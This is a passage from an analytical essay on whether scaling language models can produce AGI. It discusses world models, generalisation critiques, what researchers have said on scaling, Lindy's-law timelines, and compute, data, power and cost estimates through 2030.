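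AGI might not need such a learner, though. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. That is over 130,000 times as far as a Florida teenager would drive in the 50 supervised hours that a licence requires, at 30 miles an hour. But each teenager has to start from scratch, whereas Waymo can copy what its system has learned into every car, so even expensive training may cost little per copy.

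Copying doesn't help where the data never existed in bulk, as in a new field of science or a firm with its own procedures. Inefficiency also matters if text runs out before models become good enough. The sceptic in *Will scaling work?*, a dialogue between a sceptic and a believer, estimates that the available text falls short by a factor of 100,000. Otherwise, the importance of inefficiency depends on the definition of AGI. A system that must read 25 trillion words to match an adult fails François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, but it could still meet a definition based on the work a system can do.

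### Predicting the world instead of the text

LeCun has a more specific proposal than most sceptics. Before he left Meta in 2025, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", according to the publication Transformer. He believes that an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it. An agent can use this model to test a plan before acting. He also argues that errors compound over long answers, but that argument is weaker.

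Language models predict the next token from a limited set of possibilities. Video is much harder to predict. If a camera films a car approaching a junction on a windy day, a model that has to predict every pixel of the next second must predict how each leaf on the trees will move. That is impossible, and also irrelevant to where the car will be.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It has two main parts. An encoder, E, turns a piece of video into a list of numbers, and a predictor, P, uses the list for one piece, x, to predict the list for another, y. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and the real thing:

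distance between P(E(x)) and E(y)

Because the model compares lists of numbers rather than images, the encoder can omit the leaves and keep the car's position and speed. But the encoder could also give the same list for every video, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. Designers have to prevent this, for instance by computing E(y) with a second copy of the encoder that changes more slowly than the first.

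Meta tested the idea on robots with V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025. The researchers first trained it on more than a million hours of video. They then used 62 hours of robot recordings to teach a predictor how a movement of the arm changes the scene. To give the robot a task, they showed it a picture of the desired result. The model predicted the results of many possible sequences of movements, chose the sequence whose result came closest to the picture, carried out its first movement, then repeated the process. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent for picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new surroundings.

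This is evidence that a model can plan with abstract predictions, though the tasks were short and took place on a table top. The model did not learn like a child, since a million hours is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is aiming for a much broader model, one that predicts the effects of actions in any domain. According to Transformer, its supporters hope that such a model could break down a goal like entering a new market into steps, as managers do. The robot demonstration from LeCun's years at Meta does not show this, because moving a cup is much simpler than planning a product launch.

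His opponents can answer that language models already build world models, because these help them predict text. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It was never shown a board or told the rules, but the researchers could work out from its internal numbers which squares each player occupied. When they changed those numbers to represent a flipped piece, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using this information to choose its moves.

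An internal model can also be wrong in ways that ordinary tests miss. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes in New York. The transformers gave valid directions almost every time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by those directions, it included streets that don't exist, some of which passed over others. Closing 1 per cent of the streets cut one transformer's accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent. It had learned enough about the city to give directions under normal conditions, but a taxi driver who knew the real map would have coped with the detours.

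The chapter on embodied AI in the AAAI report instead attributes such failures to the inability of a system that only watches or reads to test what causes what. An agent that acts can push something and see whether it moves. But the chapter adds that a body is not strictly necessary for learning causes. RL lets a language model act on software and see the consequences, and Astra had to work out the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game by experiment. Astra has much less experience of physical objects, which matters for robots but matters less under definitions of AGI that count only non-physical work.

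The need for world models also does not imply that scaling will fail. At the start of 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for "massive generative models that simulate the world", according to Transformer. Those would be large models that produce images and video, the approach LeCun rejects. If they work, world models will be another kind of model that companies have scaled up.

### Rules that hold outside the training data

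Vafa's taxi routes are an example of a problem Gary Marcus has written about since the 1990s. People can learn a rule and apply it to anything, but a neural network may learn something that agrees with the rule only on cases like those in its training data.

His classic example is copying. Suppose a simple network has four inputs and four outputs, and its training examples are even numbers in binary, such as 0110 and 1010. It must produce the same digits that it receives. A person who saw these examples would copy 1111 as 1111. The network gives 1110. Training changes the strength of a connection by an amount proportional to

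error × input

and the last input was 0 in every example, so the connection from the last input to the last output never changed. The network had only learned that the last digit is always 0.

Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that handle symbols and explicit rules. The rule "output x, whatever x is" contains a variable, so it covers odd numbers as well as even ones. Symbolic programs can also guarantee a correct answer, which is why engineers use them to verify chip designs. AAAI reports that 61.8 per cent of the survey respondents who answered questions on reasoning thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. But these respondents chose to answer those questions, so their views may not be typical of everyone who took the survey.

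The copying example no longer applies as it stands, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position in the text and so can learn to copy a digit wherever it appears. A language model can also use rules that aren't built into its network, by writing a program and running it. In July 2025, Marcus argued that the code tools in o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated neurosymbolic AI. He has a point, since an interpreter follows symbolic rules exactly. But the interpreters already existed, and the models became good at using them through more training, which supporters of scale would have predicted. Under the scale-plus-improvement reading, both sides can cite the models' use of code tools as evidence.

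A program is only useful once someone has stated the problem precisely. Much work comes without such a statement, and current systems are less dependable at it. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 16 hours. If it had made errors at a constant rate, its 80 per cent horizon would have been at least 5.2 hours, but METR measured just over 3. The model could therefore succeed at some very long tasks and fail at much shorter ones.

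Sutskever thinks this unevenness is the main problem. He told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that this explains why they can do so well on tests and still make elementary mistakes at work. Kautz expects a less radical solution, in which teams of agents continually check each other's facts. More checking uses more inference compute, so if this works, it will be evidence for the whole-recipe reading.

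### Who has given up on scaling?

Sutskever helped to build the early GPT models, so his doubts about scale carry more weight than a lifelong critic's. In the November 2025 interview, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was now in "the age of research again, just with big computers". He clarified soon afterwards that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

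Sam Altman's position is less clear. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him telling students early in 2026 that he bet there was another architecture to find, "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". The remark, probably from a talk on 14 February at TreeHacks, a Stanford hackathon, attracted attention in March. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* presented it as a retreat, because Altman had claimed fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

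Altman was answering a question about which research areas were undervalued, so "concedes that we need" overstates his position. He added that models had finally become clever enough to help with the search. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was largely one of efficiency, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate at a factor of 352 in compute. Someone can expect another gain of that size and still think that AGI is possible without it. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), Altman also said at the event that GPT-2 had convinced him the scaling hypothesis was fundamentally right, and he told second-year students that they would graduate into a world with AGI.

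In a later talk at Stanford, Sam Altman said more bluntly that betting against the scaling of language models now "feels quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He accepted that world models matter for robotics and that language models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that need a lot of judgement.

Marcus lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who are no longer "on board" with pure scaling, along with Sutskever and LeCun. However, LeCun never supported pure scaling, and Hassabis has taken a middle position. In December 2025, Hassabis said that developers must push scaling as far as it will go because it will be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it, though he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary.

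Amodei makes the clearest case for scaling. In his interview with Patel, he said he still believed what he wrote in 2017, that compute, data and a few other basic factors matter far more than clever techniques. The Decoder reports that he has recently made remarks similar to Altman's. All these people have a financial interest in the debate. Altman and Amodei need investors to pay for larger models, while Sutskever and LeCun have raised money by promising a different approach.

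### If something is missing, is AGI far off?

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), by Scott Alexander, an essayist who writes about AI, disputes the common inference that AGI is decades away because language models lack something. Alexander grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and considers how new it would have to be. He argues that because the human brain is a neural network, AGI will very likely use one too, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun objects only to language models, which are much more recent than deep learning. The missing breakthrough might therefore be about as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning.

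To estimate how long that might take, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In a simple version, the chance that the wait ends within t years is

t / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010. The formula reproduces his estimates and also gives the later dates he leaves out.

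| Size of breakthrough | T (years) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should allow a 25 per cent chance that it will be developed within three to five years. He expects the wait to be shorter than the formula implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast and AI systems will increasingly help them. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but most of that time was spent building up scale, and a new method could use the computers that companies already have.

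The argument works against people who are certain that AGI is far off. It gives less support to the view that AGI is near, because the same formula leaves a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years, or more than 48 years for a breakthrough the size of deep learning. Alexander's own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone applying Lindy's law in 1976 would have expected the next landmark by about 1985.

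It also assumes that the next breakthrough will be the one AGI needs. If several are missing, the odds get worse quickly. If each of the six problems in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* required its own breakthrough the size of the transformer, independent of the rest, the chance of solving all six within three years of Alexander's essay would be 0.25⁶, or about 1 in 4,000. However, one discovery might solve several of them. A more efficient way of learning, for example, could both improve generalisation and make continual learning practical.

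A new method also might not benefit from existing computers as much as Alexander expects. If Sutton is right that an agent has to learn from the consequences of its actions, some of that learning will be limited by how long those consequences take to appear. A system that launches a product has to wait months to find out whether people want it, even with a larger data centre.

Some sceptics are far more confident than these uncertainties allow. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000, partly because of unsolved problems in basic research. Even if all six independent breakthroughs were necessary, Lindy's law would give about a 0.6 per cent chance of having them by then, which is several times higher than the paper's figure. Researchers who think something is missing often expect to find it fairly soon. In October 2025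 Karpathy estimated about ten years, and Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. If they are right and AGI requires a fundamentally new method, it could arrive in the 2030s and the strong scaling hypothesis would still be false.

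## Can data, chips and power carry scaling much further?

Even if a large enough transformer would be an AGI, developers may be unable to build one that large. *Will scaling work?*, Dwarkesh Patel's dialogue from December 2023, shows how easily people confuse whether such a model would be an AGI with whether it can be built. The sceptic warns that text will run out long before language models become reliable. The believer replies that this concedes the main point, because if the size of the internet is the only obstacle to getting a human-level mind from a few hundred lines of code, intelligence is surprisingly easy to produce. Both could be right, depending on how much compute an AGI would take and how much developers can get.

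### The Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a way to estimate how much compute human-level work would take. The method is called the Direct Approach because it extrapolates scaling laws, without Cotra's comparisons with the brain. It assumes that a model is competent at a task if an expert can't tell its work from a person's. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to tell a chess model from a human grandmaster, the model must play at about grandmaster level, because most games are shorter than that and its mistakes would otherwise reveal it sooner.

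The calculation for text has four steps:

1. Take the model's loss above the floor E, which measures how far its probabilities are from those of real text. Call this gap g, in nats per token.
2. Imagine an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities and starts with even odds on whether a person or the model wrote a text. Each token provides g nats of evidence on average, so the judge needs about 1.76/g tokens to be 90 per cent sure.
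3. Allow for human judges, who miss most of this evidence. If they need s times as many tokens as the ideal judge, they need k = 1.76 × s/g.
4. Choose a k long enough to contain the hardest reasoning in the task, solve for g, and use the scaling law to find the least compute that makes the gap so small.

The 1.76 is 0.8 × ln 9. Being 90 per cent sure means odds of 9 to 1, and the factor of 0.8 accounts for the one time in ten that the judge settles on the wrong answer.

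The default values in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* come partly from polls of Epoch's own staff. For scientific research, they put k between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000, and s at about 53. The gap then has to be

g = 1.76 × 53 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0044 nats

With the constants DeepMind published for Chinchilla, the most compute-efficient training run with such a small gap takes about 10³⁵ operations. The sceptic in *Will scaling work?* uses the same figure for an AI that could write a scientific paper, but treats it as a requirement, whereas Barnett and Besiroglu's method gives an upper bound. Imitating scientists one token at a time is probably a hard way to learn science, and reinforcement learning or longer reasoning might need much less compute. Epoch AI allows for easier methods by lowering its estimates, which reduces 10³⁵ to about 10³².

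### How secure is the target?

The estimate is extremely sensitive to its inputs. Loss falls so slowly with compute that doubling k multiplies the compute by about 90. If human judges are 10 times slower than an ideal one (s = 10), the method gives 7 × 10³⁹ operations. If they are 290 times slower, it gives 2 × 10³⁰. Both values of s are within the range Epoch's staff considered plausible. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested measuring s by showing volunteers a text one word at a time until they are 90 per cent sure who wrote it.

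The choice of Chinchilla constants also matters. The table gives the number of operations needed using the published constants and the corrected ones, with s fixed at 53.

| Length the model must sustain | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens, an average scientific paper | 2 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 21,000 tokens, the midpoint of the default range | 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³² |

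All four estimates use the same method, but the largest is more than 500,000 times the smallest. Even the corrected constants are not precise enough for this purpose. The loss has to come within 0.0044 nats of the floor, but the two fits place the floor 0.13 nats apart, about 30 times that margin.

A reader of Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* raised a different problem. DeepMind fitted its formula to general internet text, and developers may already have used all the scientific papers they can get. If so, more web pages could keep lowering the average loss without making a model any better at science.

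Barnett's central estimate of the compute required was between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations with the algorithms of 2022, and he considered 10⁴⁰ a reasonable hard upper bound. He also thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting. A reply in the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* estimates the requirement at about 10³², give or take three orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers stress-test influential compute-based forecasts, just as they stress-test climate models.

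### Twelve years at the current pace

The largest published estimates for a training run are about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The distance to 10³⁵ is therefore

10³⁵ / (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10⁸

or a little over eight factors of ten. If training compute grew fivefold a year, covering that distance would take about 12 years. At fourfold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues give for the past decade, it would take about 14.

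The cost would keep either rate from lasting that long. Epoch AI assumes a dollar bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2023. If that amount grows 1.5-fold a year, in line with the hardware trend Genewein and colleagues report, a run of 10³⁵ operations in 2038 would cost about $570 trillion. World economic output in 2023 was about $117 trillion.

The target assumes 2022 algorithms, so better ones would shorten the wait. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, covering the same distance would take about eight years. The corrected constants give a target of 3 × 10³², which is less than a factor of a million away and would take a little over five years at the same rates. Both estimates still depend on spending growing 2.5-fold every year.

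### How much text is there?

Training text has grown much more slowly than compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites a growth rate of 3 per cent a year for web text.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the total. They estimated that Google indexes about 250 billion web pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, their median is 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They judged that only 10 to 40 per cent of this text is good enough to train on, but that training on it several times would be as useful as having three to five times as much text. This gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

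At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters, the bottom of Barak's range for AGI, would need

20 × 10 trillion = 200 trillion tokens

or half the effective stock. A model with 20 trillion parameters would use all of it, in a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. One with 100 trillion parameters, the top of his range, would need five times as much text as there is.

Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. They assumed training sets would grow 2.4-fold a year. Published figures have grown more slowly, from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024 to 33.55 trillion for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 in 2026, or about 1.5-fold a year. From Microsoft's figure, reaching 400 trillion tokens would take about three years at the faster rate and six at the slower. The leading companies may train on more, but they don't publish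 their totals.

Larger models can only partly make up for scarce text. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 400 trillion tokens would have a loss 0.0095 nats above the floor, more than twice the target gap of 0.0044 in the Direct Approach's main example. If the formula holds that far, no amount of compute would let pretraining on the existing stock of public text reach that target.

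### Training on the same text again

Repetition helps at first. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which up to about four passes through the data worked almost as well as new text. Further passes still brought meaningful gains up to about 16, and the gains ended at 40. Muennighoff and colleagues described this with a formula for the effective amount of data:

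effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* determines how quickly the benefit of repetition fades. If R* is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times. More passes can't raise the total above 16 times.

Later experiments found that too much repetition does harm, because the model starts to memorise its training text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to

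R × N / U

where N is the number of parameters. Large models therefore suffer most from repetition. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, the original Chinchilla formula recommended 10 passes with a model of 700 million parameters. Their own formula recommended 3 passes with 2.2 billion parameters. When they trained both, the larger model had the lower loss, by about 0.14 nats.

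Kim and colleagues investigated how well developers could train models with unlimited compute but limited text, using only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Larger models did better than smaller ones once the researchers raised weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Averaging the predictions of separately trained models helped further. Three models of 300 million parameters each, combined in this way, beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. In the limit of very many, very large models, their best method needed 5.17 times less data than the standard one.

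Other methods have smaller measured benefits. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained models on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, which makes memorising harder. This was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. They found that the Chinchilla formula fits poorly when data are repeated, because its penalty for scarce data is the same for models of every size. In their experiments, scarce data harmed larger models more.

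If the 5.17-fold gain held for the largest models, 400 trillion tokens would be as useful for training as about 2,000 trillion without it, enough for a run of roughly 10³⁰ operations by the 20-token rule. That is a large extrapolation, because Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on nearly 170,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues used. The full gain also assumes unlimited compute, which no developer has.

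### Other sources of data

Paying people to write more would be too slow and expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Private text is more plentiful, with about a quadrillion tokens each on social media platforms and messaging apps. Adding it to the public web would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But training on private messages would violate their senders' privacy, much of the text is low quality, and competing companies own it.

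Villalobos and colleagues thought images and video would not add enough data to prevent a shortage. They put the available images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and video at 1,350 trillion, together about three times the raw text on the indexed web. Scientific instruments produce far more, including millions of terabytes of genetic data a year, but it is unclear how much a language model would learn from such data.

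Models can also generate their own training data. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But when researchers repeatedly train models on earlier models' output, the text can become more uniform and less realistic, though mixing in human writing reduces the problem. Villalobos and colleagues found the evidence mixed overall but promising where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, programming and games. For ordinary text, Kim and colleagues report that training a new model on the output of another model of the same size lowered the loss.

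RL environments, such as programming tasks with automatic tests, avoid much of this difficulty because the tests show which attempts worked. In 2023, Patel's sceptic could still say that nobody had shown that RL increased a model's underlying abilities. Reasoning models have since made great progress in mathematics and programming, though researchers dispute how much of this ability the models already had before RL. Genewein and colleagues think data from models' own interactions with simulations and the real world may overcome the shortage relatively smoothly.

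Patel's forecast depended on whether models could learn from data they generated themselves. He gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040. If models could not learn this way, he expected them never to get near the floor of the scaling laws.

### Chips, power and money

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, August 2024) examined four constraints on training runs: electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency. Latency is the delay as data pass through a model's layers and between chips, which limits how many training steps fit into a given time. The paper concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. This is 400 times the largest published estimate of the compute used in a training run.

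Such a run would take 58 million Nvidia H100s 100 days, with the chips working at 40 per cent of their top speed. At about 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 40 gigawatts, roughly the output of 40 large nuclear reactors. Chips that did five times as much work per watt would still need 8 gigawatts. Villalobos and colleagues noted that American grids were already struggling to supply data centres, and that new transmission capacity often takes many years to plan and build.

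Memory is also a constraint. A run of this size would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters under the 20-token rule. The parameters would fill the memory of about 1,000 H100s at 16 bits each. Training needs more memory for intermediate results, and each copy of the finished model that serves users needs enough memory to hold all the parameters.

The cost seems manageable by comparison. If the number of operations a dollar buys grows by half each year from Epoch AI's 2023 figure, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030 would cost about $30 billion. Epoch AI assumes that the most anyone would spend on a single run is between 0.0137 and 1.46 per cent of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. At 2030 prices, that would buy between 10²⁹ and 10³¹ operations. These figures exclude the cost of experiments and of serving users.

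### How much further by 2030?

The table compares these limits with the largest published training estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Limit or target | Operations | Factors of ten to go |
|---|---|---|
| Public text runs out, models trained on extra text to make them cheaper to use | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 |
| Public text runs out, 20 tokens per parameter | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2.0 |
| Feasible run in 2030, given power, chips, data and latency | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2.6 |
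| Most that anyone would spend on one run, at 2030 prices | 10²⁹ to 10³¹ | 2.3 to 4.3 |
| Direct Approach for 21,000 tokens, corrected constants | 3 × 10³² | 5.8 |
| Direct Approach for 21,000 tokens, published constants | 10³⁵ | 8.3 |

The estimates of Villalobos, Sevilla and their colleagues therefore suggest that scaling by another two to two and a half factors of ten by 2030 is feasible. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues suggested that effective compute, which includes better algorithms, might grow another 1,000-fold by the end of the decade. At their rates, hardware and spending would contribute about 50-fold over three years, or 1.7 factors of ten. They consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its limits by the end of the decade.

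A shortage of text would most weaken the pretraining-only reading of "scale alone". With enough text, going from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁹ operations would remove about two-thirds of the remaining loss above the floor, by the corrected formula. If the resulting model were not an AGI, supporters could still say that a larger one would be, but would have no practical way to build it. Developers might reach only one of the Direct Approach estimates above by 2030, the much lower target of 2 × 10²⁹ operations for text the length of an average scientific paper.

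Under the whole-recipe reading, scaling depends less on text, because developers can spend extra compute on RL and inference instead. It still needs chips, power and money. If spending stopped growing and hardware alone improved 1.5-fold a year, each further tenfold increase in compute would take almost six years, compared with less than two at the recent rate. AGI could then be decades away even if the recipe would eventually produce it.

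On the scale-plus-improvement reading, better algorithms could make up for much of a slowdown in compute growth. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year while spending stayed flat, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, or tenfold about every year and a half. But algorithmic progress partly depends on compute, so the slowdown would probably affect it too.
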